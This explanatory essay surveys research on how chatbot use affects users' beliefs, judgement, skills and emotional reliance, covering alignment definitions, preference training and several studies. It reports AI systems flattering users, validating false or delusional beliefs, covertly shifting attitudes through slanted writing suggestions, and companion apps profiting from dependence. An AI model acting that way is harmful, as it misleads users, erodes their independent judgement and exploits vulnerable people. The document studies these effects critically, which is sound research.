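# Should AI Ethics Cover Users' Epistemic and Emotional Health as Well as Model Alignment?

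## What alignment means and what the question asks

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people mean them to. Most of the work concerns whether the systems follow instructions, tell the truth, refuse dangerous requests and stay under human control. As chatbots have become everyday products, some researchers have begun to ask how months of regular use affect a person's beliefs, judgement, feelings and relationships. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use standalone AI systems at more than a billion a month. Researchers disagree about whether AI ethics should cover these effects on users alongside the behaviour of models, partly because they use the same words for different things.

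In a hypothetical case, a man has fallen out with his brother over their late mother's house. Every evening he describes the quarrel to a chatbot, which tells him that his anger makes sense and that his reading of the will sounds right. The chatbot never insults anyone, gives dangerous instructions or breaks its company's content rules. Six months later, the man is wrongly convinced that he has a legal claim, and he has stopped ringing the two friends who used to argue with him.

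Someone who wanted to know what went wrong could look at the model's behaviour by reading the transcripts and checking the answers against the rules and the facts. They could look at the man's epistemic health (roughly, how well he forms beliefs and reasons for himself) and emotional health (how well he copes and keeps up relationships), and compare both with six months earlier. Or they could look at the relationship over time, to see whether the model's easy agreement led him to bring increasingly one-sided versions of the story, which the model then agreed with even more readily.

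The three assessments can give different results. Grief also isolates people who have never used a chatbot, so the man's decline doesn't prove that anything was wrong with the model. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, notes that a well-aligned system can cause harm by accident or through effects outside the model, and that a misaligned one may happen to cause none. Clean transcripts don't prove that the man is fine, either. The relationship is probably the hardest of the three to assess, because each answer may look harmless when read alone. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, note that much of what science knows about how people interact with computers comes from single-session experiments.

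### Narrow and broad alignment

The best-known narrow definition comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This definition covers the system's motives but not its knowledge or skill. In his example, a system buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts this behaviour as aligned but mistaken.

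By this standard the man's chatbot may well be aligned with him. If it took him to want agreement, and he really wanted to know where he stood, then it bought apples. (Christiano adds that an aligned system would also try to find out what H wants, and would weigh up when a question is worth the interruption. A chatbot that never once asked looks worse on that count.)

Christiano concedes that "trying" is an awkward word to apply to software. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), scientists largely don't know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so a lot of current research uses a plainer definition of alignment: "ensuring that AI behaves as intended."

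That leaves open whose intentions count. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation among the AI system, the user, the developer and society, and a system can go wrong by favouring one of them to the detriment of another. If the man's chatbot agrees with him because agreement keeps subscribers, and the company is content with that, the chatbot serves the developer's intentions but fails the user. Lange (2026) discusses this kind of failure in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, citing Gabriel and Keeling's earlier observation that standard descriptions of the alignment problem tend to miss it. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) would replace the question "is it aligned?" with whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve it.

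On the broad definition, an aligned system does what is good. Between the narrow and the broad lies a range of targets, which the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, set out as a list of six. Here they are, applied to the man and his brother:

| The system aligns with | What the chatbot would do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Draft the angry letter he asks for |
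| Expressed intentions | Draft a letter that does what he meant it to do, such as getting a reply |
| Revealed preferences | Keep agreeing, since he returns every evening when it does |
| Informed preferences | Explain what the will says, since he would want to know before he sues |
| Interest or well-being | Do what is best for him, which may mean urging him to ring his friends |
| Values | Do what it morally ought to do, which brings in the brother's side as well |

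Gabriel objects to each of the earlier targets. People's choices, for instance, are a poor guide to what is good for them, because people choose harmful things out of ignorance or addiction. He thinks well-being is a better target, and he treats respect for human interests, alongside safety, as a rough boundary condition for acceptable AI. But he thinks well-being is incomplete too, because stealing might be in someone's interest and that doesn't entitle them to steal. He concludes that AI should be aligned with moral principles, chosen by a fair process because people disagree about values. So the user's well-being was on a list of possible alignment targets two years before ChatGPT came out.

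One reason to prefer the narrow definition is that the broad one turns "aligned" into a general term of praise. Ajeya Cotra argues in *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"* that a perfectly aligned system merely won't deliberately disregard its designers' intent, which isn't enough to make AI good for the world. Großmann objects that if any bad outcome counts as evidence of misalignment, then misalignment explains every failure and nobody can show that the explanation is false. He imagines an AI system that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If alignment is judged by consequences, that system could become misaligned decades later because of what other people did with the invention.

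Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three ideals in the machine learning literature: doing tasks reliably, not contributing to harmful social trends, and not taking over. They place work on relationships between users and AI systems under the second, along with complaints that recommender systems encourage addiction even when they do exactly what their designers want. The ideals can also conflict. A model that makes fewer things up misleads its users less, but researchers who fear an AI takeover may object that it is also more capable.

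All these definitions treat model alignment as a property of an AI system, which is aligned when its behaviour follows the goals and principles that people mean it to follow. They differ over whose goals those are. The choice of definition determines whether the man's decline can count as an alignment failure, but not whether anyone should do something about it.

### Where AI ethics differs

AI ethics is a field that studies more than the properties of models. For example, a bank's system might refuse a loan as the bank intends but give the applicant no reason. The system is aligned with the bank, but we can still ask whether the bank should use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes technical AI safety, "sometimes called 'alignment'", as closely related to AI ethics but not identical with it. One reason it gives is that some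 moral considerations aren't about consequences. Another is that ethics should also work out what kind of future is worth wanting.

AI ethics took shape as a field from the mid-2010s. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) lists the principles it formed around: fairness, transparency, privacy, sustainability and accountability. The list doesn't name users' beliefs and feelings, but the field already covers them, since the Stanford entry has sections on manipulation and on companionship with machines. The open question is how much weight the field should give them.

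A practical obstacle is that ethics and safety researchers mostly work apart. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80% of collaborations stay within one of the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, gathered 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% of the papers they could score as disengaged. That number probably overstates the hostility, because a paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest score, and many technical papers have no reason to mention it. But researchers divided this way could easily miss a subject that requires studying both transcripts and people.

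### Preference training and sycophancy

Chatbots get much of their manner from preference training, which means training a model on people's ratings or comparisons of its answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It goes roughly like this:

1. Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text, usually after some practice on good example answers.
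2. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a human rater picks the better one. Raters do this many thousands of times.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. It gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean 50% and a lead of one point means about 73%.
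4. The chatbot answers fresh questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training process adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from where it started.

There are variants. As Großmann explains, one method learns from the comparisons directly, and another uses written principles to generate the feedback.

The score in step 3 represents how much a rater liked an answer on reading it. The rater is someone other than the man, and nobody in the process knows whether the man still calls his friends.

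Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Kirk and colleagues describe it as a by-product of training models to maximise approval, and the steps above show how that could happen without anyone wanting it. Suppose that raters choosing between two otherwise equal answers pick the more flattering one 55% of the time. The reward model then learns a bonus for flattery of about 0.2 points. The bonus is small, but step 4 pushes the chatbot towards flattery whenever that is an option.

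Because this definition includes the words "at the expense of", it covers telling a man whose mother has died that his reading of the will sounds right when it doesn't, but not being kind to him or agreeing with a user who is right. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy a growing checklist of constraints and still be sycophantic, which is how the man's chatbot could have this fault while staying within its content rules for six months.

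### Three senses of "responsible"

People who argue about such cases often use "responsible" without specifying whether they mean that someone caused a harm, deserves blame for it, or has a duty to prevent it.

Causing is the most neutral. A storm can cause harm, and so can a chatbot, though on the standard philosophical view today's AI systems aren't the sort of thing that can deserve blame. Blame depends on what a person knew or could have known. Großmann draws the comparison with negligence law, in which courts judge an act by what was knowable at the time and don't reason backwards from the result. A duty can exist before any harm happens, and even if none ever does. Lange argues that developers owe their users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, because developers control systems that users rely on and cannot inspect. A company could breach those duties, on his account, without hurting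 a single user. (This is a philosophical proposal, and courts have not settled the matter.)

The three can apply to different people. Suppose an update made the man's chatbot more flattering. A manager who had seen the change in test results released the update anyway, and has since left for another job. The man's isolation has several causes, including his own decision to stop ringing his friends. The manager is mainly to blame, but the duty to fix the model belongs to whoever controls its training now, including a new head of product who started last week and has done nothing wrong.

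So even if the user's choices contributed to the harm, we can infer very little from that about who deserves blame or who should act. Several parties can also have duties at once. In the Stanford entry's example, the maker is responsible for a car's technical safety, the driver for the driving, the mechanic for the maintenance and the public authorities for the roads. The maker must still fit working brakes even though the driver has a duty to pay attention.

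### The possible answers

There are four main positions on where users' health belongs:

- It is already part of alignment, because a system that leaves its users worse off isn't doing what it should.
- It is a separate subject of equal standing, with its own evidence and its own experts.
- It matters, but it belongs to consumer protection or public health, which already deal with products that hurt their users.
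- It should stay out of AI ethics, because it burdens users with looking after themselves or patronises them about what is good for them.

Kirk and colleagues and Laukkonen and colleagues both hold versions of the view that users' epistemic and emotional health is part of alignment. The Stanford entry gives some support to the view that it is a matter for consumer protection, since it says existing rules on product safety, liability and honest advertising seem to take care of many concerns about robots. Lange would reply that a long-running AI assistant isn't an ordinary purchase, because the user receives continuing support and the developer can change the assistant at any time. Laukkonen and colleagues, who want AI to promote human flourishing, share their opponents' worry about patronising people, and warn that their own programme could become paternalistic if it ignores how much people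 differ about the good life.

The "part of alignment" and "separate but equal" positions differ partly in wording, since a company could take the same steps under either heading. But the label also affects whether the work goes to engineers who test models or psychologists who follow people over months. The consumer-protection view raises a different question, whether regulators and health agencies should act in place of AI researchers. All three positions assume that regular use changes what people believe and how they feel, and establishing this requires evidence about users.

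## Users' epistemic health

Epistemic health is a person's capacity to form accurate, well-calibrated beliefs and to judge and reason for themselves. It has five parts:

- accurate beliefs
- confidence that matches the evidence, so that about 80% of the things a person feels 80% sure of turn out to be true (this is what "well-calibrated" means)
- trust in sources that matches how reliable those sources are
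- independent judgement, the ability to weigh reasons and reach a view without someone else supplying it
- retained skill, such as still being able to do the sums or read the contract unaided

A person can do well on some of these and badly on others. The man who quarrelled with his brother holds a false belief about the will, is far too sure of it, and puts more trust in a chatbot that agrees with him than in two friends who didn't. But his reasoning may be as good as ever. If he is drawing sensible conclusions from bad information, better information would help him more than a course in critical thinking.

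### Deference, unwanted skills and false confidence

Suppose a user can answer 70 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a model can answer 90, and their mistakes are independent. Only the model will be right on about 27 questions, and only the user on about 7. If she always accepts the model's answer, her score rises from 70 to 90, and it would be odd to call that a decline in her epistemic health. But she also gets wrong the 7 or so questions that only she would have answered correctly. And if an update cuts the model's score to 60, a user who defers out of habit will score below her original 70, probably without noticing. Her deference is healthy if it would change with the model's reliability.

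Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Who's in Charge?* that deferring to an AI system does harm when it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit the person's own values. They point out that most people treat doctors as authorities, and that this is usually appropriate.

People don't reliably adjust their trust, though. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025), participants judged whether arrays of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw the answer of a biased AI system. They switched their answer on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, and on 0.3% of the trials where it agreed. Interacting with the system increased their own bias.

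Sharma and colleagues don't count it as a loss of empowerment when someone who has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. They think losing a skill matters only if it was integral to seeing the world accurately or acting on one's values. That seems right for epistemic health too, so "retained skill" should cover the skills a person wants to keep or needs to check what they hear. The second group is larger than it looks because using AI well also takes expertise. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a review by researchers at Google, that people need expertise to write good prompts and review the output, and that heavy reliance on AI may wear down that expertise.

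A user who becomes more confident and less accurate is an easier case to judge but a harder one to detect. Say she used to be right 70% of the time and felt 70% sure, and after a year of daily use she is right 60% of the time and feels 90% sure. Both her accuracy and her calibration have worsened, which is a decline by any standard. But if a company surveyed her, she would probably say the chatbot had improved her thinking, because she would notice her greater confidence but not her extra errors.

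### Disempowerment potential in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for problems of this kind in 1,499,397 consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts the user's view of reality, value judgements or actions.

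To protect users' privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each of those as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of distortion.

| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe | Severe cases | At 100 million conversations a day |
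|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms delusional beliefs or supplies fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 | about 77,000 |
| Value judgement | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | about 48,000 |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions and actions across different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | about 17,000 |

The paper puts the rate of severe reality distortion at 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) and the rates of the other two kinds between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The more exact rates for those two kinds come from Anthropic's own summary of the study. Mild cases were far more common, between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 for each kind.

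The last column is calculated by division, using the paper's assumption of 100 million conversations a day. (Sharma and colleagues get 76,000 for the first row because they start from the rounded percentage.) The estimates also depend on other chatbots and their users resembling Claude and its users, and Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary substantially between companies. Adding the rows together could count some conversations more than once. The rows also count conversations rather than people, so one person could account for several.

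The rating rules make finer distinctions than the table shows. If the chatbot tells the man that his anger makes sense, that doesn't count under any heading, because reassurance about feelings isn't a distortion. If it agrees with his misreading of the will, that could count as reality distortion. If it then calls his brother selfish, it is making its own value judgement, which could count under the second heading.

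Reality distortion most often occurred when Claude sycophantically validated something the user already believed, and these beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling. Claude rarely invented false claims outright. In the severe cases, it answered claims about surveillance plots or divine missions with words like "CONFIRMED", and users built further claims on each confirmation. Users seeking value judgements typically asked whether they were in the wrong and got a verdict on somebody's character. Those who wanted help deciding how to act asked what to say to a partner or relative, and Claude wrote them a complete script. Users mostly sought these answers out, and few pushed back.

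The rates also depend heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind (nearer 9.5% in Anthropic's chart), compared with under 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of the traffic. The overall figures therefore partly reflect how many people use Claude for coding. A chatbot used mainly for personal advice could have a much higher overall rate even if it behaved the same way.

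The study also tracked four "amplifying factors", which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, severe attachment to the AI in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and treating it as a supreme authority in 1 in 3,900. Disempowerment potential mostly rose with the severity of each factor, but the user's situation may explain some of this correlation, since a person in crisis may already hold a distorted belief when the conversation begins.

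The user ratings come from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. Approval fell below average when the transcript contained signs that users had actually acted or made judgments against their own values. This is partly a result of the method, because those signs included expressions of regret.

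False beliefs were the exception. Users who seemed to have adopted one and acted on it still gave above-average ratings. That is what one would expect from people who don't know that they are wrong, and it makes user ratings a poor instrument for this part of epistemic health. (People who bother to rate a conversation may also differ from those who don't.)

To check the automated ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations, giving 350 ratings in all. Opus matched the person's ratings exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is good but less impressive than it first sounds, because two raters picking among four levels at random would come within one level of each other about 62% of the time.

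A bigger problem is that severe cases are rare. About 1,140 conversations in the sample, or 0.076%, were rated severe for reality distortion. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to 0.5% of the 110,233 conversations it read, it would produce about 550 false alarms, nearly half the total. A check on 50 conversations is far too small to reveal an error rate that low. The first filter also missed cases. In a separate test, it threw out about 12% of the conversations that the full rating would have marked as moderate or severe. The paper warns against treating its rates as precise, and "1 in 1,300" is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

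Signs of actual harm were even rarer. Opus identified users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and users who regretted their actions in 0.018%. Some of the latter had sent messages drafted by Claude and then complained that the words weren't their own. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it. But they could check Opus's ratings against only a handful of examples.

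Even perfect ratings wouldn't show whether AI use changes users' capacities, such as their ability to reason, because the framework deliberately covers only outcomes. A user may leave a conversation with a false belief but still reason as well as before. Measuring changes in capacity requires testing people.

### Flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) put 11,587 personal questions and statements to 11 widely used models. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with those writers 51% of the time.

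They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States, and preregistered them by publishing the analysis plan in advance. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum, again ones where readers had found the person at fault. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the behaviour, then rated how far they felt "in the right" on a seven-point scale. People who read the endorsement scored 2.04 points higher in one experiment and 1.53 higher in the other. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a live chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got the sycophantic version scored 1.04 points higher, a difference of about 25%.

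Participants' willingness to apologise or put things right also fell, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. When they wrote to the other person, 75% of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received endorsement.

Some participants were told that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had, though the text was identical. Those told it was from an AI rated it as less trustworthy and lower in quality, yet it moved their judgement just as much. A warm, chatty tone did not change this effect either. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% better and said they were more likely to come back. They often described the flattering chatbot as objective or honest.

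A single conversation can change how sure people are that they behaved well. The third experiment less clearly shows a loss of accuracy. In the first two, the forum's verdict gives at least a rough standard, and endorsement pushed people away from it. In the third, which used live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and eight rounds of criticism might have misled a participant who had behaved well.

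The experiments also had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, and they explain that readers tended to take "neutral" replies as approval. The difference between the groups could therefore come from flattery strengthening people's conviction, criticism weakening it, or both, and it doesn't show how a typical user would compare with someone who hadn't asked anyone.

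### Biased writing assistants

A person using an AI program to write an email may be given an opinion without asking for one. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two experiments that tested this with 2,582 participants, using a program that suggested how to continue a sentence. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments.

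In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. Another saw AI suggestions of about 24 words, which the researchers had set up to favour testing and which writers could accept by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the same arguments before starting. Afterwards, people who had written with the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, which suggests that writing with the suggestions influences people beyond the effect of reading the arguments. The roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions also moved towards the AI's position.

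The second experiment, with 1,097 participants, had a stronger design because the researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks beforehand. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, but the control group's did not.

About three-quarters of the participants who got AI suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others right afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "nothing helped" in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

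Most of these topics have no answer that researchers could mark as correct, so the experiments are more relevant to independent judgement than to accuracy. Half a point is an eighth of the scale's range, which is modest for one person but could matter in a close vote if millions of people used the same assistant. The researchers introduced the bias deliberately, so their results show what a slanted assistant can do but don't measure how slanted commercial assistants are.

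### Practice and skill

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied what happens when people lose access to AI help. Their first experiment recruited 354 people online to solve 15 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

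The AI group solved 57% of those three problems and the control group solved 74%. The effect size was 0.45, measured by Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The AI group also skipped more problems (20% versus 11%), even though wrong answers carried no penalty. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of reduced persistence.

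The authors point out a flaw in this experiment. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could use the AI to pass that test. The final analysis kept 97% of the AI group but only 74% of the control group, so the control group lost more of its weakest members.

The second experiment fixed this with a short test before anyone had access to AI. It recruited 667 people and kept 585, at similar rates in both groups. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, a *d* of 0.20. The effect remained but was less than half its earlier size, with the AI group solving on average under a fifth of a problem fewer out of three. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, reportedly showed the same broad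 pattern, bringing the total to 1,222 participants.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the control group, and those who ignored the AI solved 89%. The groups had done about equally well on the initial test. But participants chose how to use the AI, and somebody who wanted to finish quickly might both ask for answers and give up on hard problems, so Liu and colleagues don't claim that asking for answers caused the difference.

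The gap may also reflect missed practice rather than lost ability. The control group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems by hand, and performance on fractions improves with practice. The distinction hardly matters for a student who is supposed to be learning fractions, but it matters a great deal for an accountant who learned them decades ago, because missing a quarter of an hour's practice would leave her no worse than she was that morning. Liu and colleagues themselves make the more cautious claim that, at minimum, AI help displaces the practice through which people build lasting competence.

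Other studies of learning point in a similar direction, though the strength of their evidence varies. Liu and colleagues place *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) among the earlier studies limited by small samples. They give more weight to a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse when working without it.

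### Evidence of benefit

The experiment by Bastani and colleagues also tested a tutor designed to support students' learning, and this version partly reduced the harm. The evidence on AI tutors is mixed, and the tutor's design seems to explain some of the difference. Denton and colleagues report that tutoring systems from before the current generation of AI improved learning. They add that newer systems can too when designers build in "scaffolding", support that helps learners do the work instead of doing it for them. In the studies they review, students without scaffolding learned less well, were less aware of what they did and didn't understand, and had less control over their own work.

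Outside education, AI help has clear immediate benefits. It reduces mental effort, speeds up work and lets people do things they otherwise couldn't. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, participants solved more problems while they had the assistant, and most people at work keep access to theirs. An employee who will always have the tool may reasonably care more about performance with it than without it. Denton and colleagues object that reliance can also create a false sense of competence, and then the employee can't tell which of the tool's answers to reject.

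Nor does persuasion always lead people away from the truth. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 article by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who found that conversations with an AI system durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. A model's power to change minds can therefore improve the accuracy of users' beliefs as well as damage it, depending on what the model argues for. (An improvement in accuracy isn't automatically an improvement in independent judgement. Someone who drops a conspiracy theory because a chatbot gave good reasons has gained more than someone who drops it because the chatbot sounded sure.)

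### Effects over months

The experiments on advice, writing and fractions are good evidence that AI can change people's confidence, attitudes and unaided performance in a single sitting. Participants were randomly assigned, so the effects can't be explained by people who were already overconfident or unskilled choosing to use AI more. But the exposures were short. Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments took about 15 minutes, Cheng and colleagues' live chats lasted eight rounds, and participants in the writing experiments each wrote one short essay.

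These results are consistent with effects that fade or effects that accumulate, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues say they don't know which to expect. The effects might fade by the next morning, as those of many laboratory experiments do, and users might learn over time when to discount a chatbot. Or each conversation might have a small lasting effect, so that a person who practises less becomes less able to practise and asks for more help. A half-point shift in attitude matters little if it disappears in a day, but the same shift repeated every week for a year could change what a person believes.

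Few longer studies exist. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Barcaui that found lasting drops in performance among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework. Denton and colleagues describe a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise. These findings favour the more worrying possibility for people who are learning or practising a demanding skill. We can infer much less from them about ordinary users who ask a chatbot about the news or their families.

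Sharma and colleagues found that, in conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise coincided roughly with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and it could also have come from changes in who used Claude, what they were willing to tell it, or which conversations they rated. The study examined each conversation separately and didn't follow individual users, so it can't distinguish people who became more dependent from new users who were already dependent.

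## Users' emotional health

Emotional health is a person's capacity to manage feelings, cope with difficulty and sustain relationships. Many people now take their personal troubles to a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% of American teenagers and over 20% of young adults use chatbots for personal support.

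A good mood at the end of a chat is weak evidence of this capacity. Suppose the man who quarrelled with his brother calls one of his old friends, who tells him he is being unfair. He may go to bed feeling worse than he would after an evening with the chatbot, but he may also be more likely to make up with his brother the following week.

Frequent use is also weak evidence of a problem. A novelist might spend six hours a day discussing her plot with a chatbot and still see her friends every weekend. Attachment is not a bad sign in itself either. Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) point out in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* that people regularly form healthy attachments to stuffed animals and fictional characters.

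### When attachment becomes emotional reliance

Emotional reliance is depending on an AI system for comfort or company so much that it displaces other support or its absence causes distress. Displacement is measured against the support a person had before or could realistically have now, so a chatbot that fills otherwise empty evenings does not count. The distress must go beyond irritation at an outage, and a reasonable threshold is that it disturbs the person's sleep, work or dealings with other people.

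According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, OpenAI similarly trains its model to discourage exclusive attachment, and clinicians helped the company define unhealthy attachment.

Three cases test the definition. The first is a housebound woman whose main company is a chatbot. A carer visits on Tuesdays, as she did before the chatbot arrived, so nothing has been displaced. But if the service closed, the woman would be as upset as anyone who loses an only companion. By the definition she is emotionally reliant, and she may still be much better off than she was without the chatbot. Taking it away would be a poor remedy. More human visitors would help, and so would a company that doesn't change or withdraw the product without warning. (Displacement can also be hard to see. If the chatbot is the reason she never joined a telephone friendship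 group, it has displaced support that she never had.)

If a widower talks every night to a simulation of his late husband, his distress when it is unavailable is hard to interpret, because it may simply be grief for the man himself. Displacement is more informative, such as whether he still sees his sister and can talk to her about the death. Schwitzgebel and Sebo think it can be healthy to mourn an AI companion as one might mourn a character in a film or video game, provided that ordinary attitudes return when the fiction ends. By that standard, the widower can weep over the simulation at night if he arranges his life the next morning as someone whose husband has died. The standard is harder to apply to a simulation than to a film, because the simulation has no set ending and will keep answering for as long as he types.

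The easiest case is a user who rehearses hard conversations with a chatbot and then has them. She might practise every evening for a fortnight before telling her mother that she is moving abroad. Denton and colleagues report that practising a difficult conversation with AI can make a person more confident in the real one. Her use is heavy and emotional, but it helps her talk to her mother. If she is still rehearsing after six months and hasn't told her mother, the rehearsal has become a substitute for the conversation.

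### What makes a bond appropriate

The definition of reliance identifies one way a bond can go wrong. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, give a more general account, written mostly at Google DeepMind and Google Research. They ask what makes human relationships appropriate and apply the answer to AI assistants that act for a user over a long period. They set only minimum requirements, leaving people free to decide what kind of relationship with an AI, if any, they want. The account has four values:

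- **Benefit.** If the burdens of a relationship consistently outweigh its benefits, there is a presumption against it.
- **Flourishing.** The relationship should leave room for the person to grow into who they want to be. Manzini and colleagues use "benefit" for separate, short-term effects on well-being and "flourishing" for the long-term effect on the whole person.
- **Autonomy.** People should act on motives of their own. For consent, this means that they are able to consent, that nobody controls their decision, and that they know the relevant facts.
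- **Care.** Whoever holds more power in the relationship should attend to the other's needs and not exploit them. In this case it is the developer.

The distinction between benefit and flourishing matters most for emotional health, because a chatbot can provide one without supporting the other. The man who quarrelled with his brother gets comfort every evening but is losing the friends who might have helped him grow out of the quarrel. The value of care is the basis for what the housebound woman is owed. Manzini and colleagues list the risk that users will come to depend on an assistant whose developer has made no adequate commitment to their needs. They acknowledge that their values come from Western ethical traditions and may not match ideas of an appropriate relationship elsewhere.

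Schwitzgebel and Sebo argue that designers should build artificial entities to evoke feelings that fit the entities' real capacities and moral status (roughly, whether they matter morally for their own sake). A design "overshoots" if a system that feels nothing evokes the love or pity appropriate to a person, and it "undershoots" if a system that can suffer is so bland that users feel nothing for it. A design can also evoke the wrong kind of feeling, as when a suffering system sounds cheerful.

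Schwitzgebel and Sebo worry about overshooting for practical as well as philosophical reasons, since feelings lead to actions. In one of their examples, a parent spends money on luxury features for a chatbot companion when the children need emergency dental care. The policy is hardest to apply when experts disagree about whether an AI system is sentient, a problem they raise themselves. But the policy would still apply if no AI system had feelings. If none has significant moral status, none should evoke feelings that only make sense towards beings that do.

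The two accounts can lead to different judgments of the same product. A company could make a companion that regularly reminds users it feels nothing, then double the price once they are attached. That product could satisfy Schwitzgebel and Sebo's policy while failing badly on care. Another companion might seem to love the housebound woman and get her through the winter. It would benefit her, but it would violate the policy unless she treated it as a kind of fiction. Manzini and colleagues' account is more useful for judging users' health, because a feeling can fit its object perfectly and still harm the person who has it. Schwitzgebel and Sebo's account better explains what is wrong with a companion that pretends to need its user.

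In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) focus more on the business of companion apps than on individual relationships. People sign up because they are lonely, and the companies earn money from continued use and the data it produces. More dependent users bring in more money, so a company can profit by prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve. Muldoon and Parke call this the "engagement–wellbeing paradox". They also think that selling companionship turns loneliness, which has social causes such as declining public services, into a private problem for each customer to manage.

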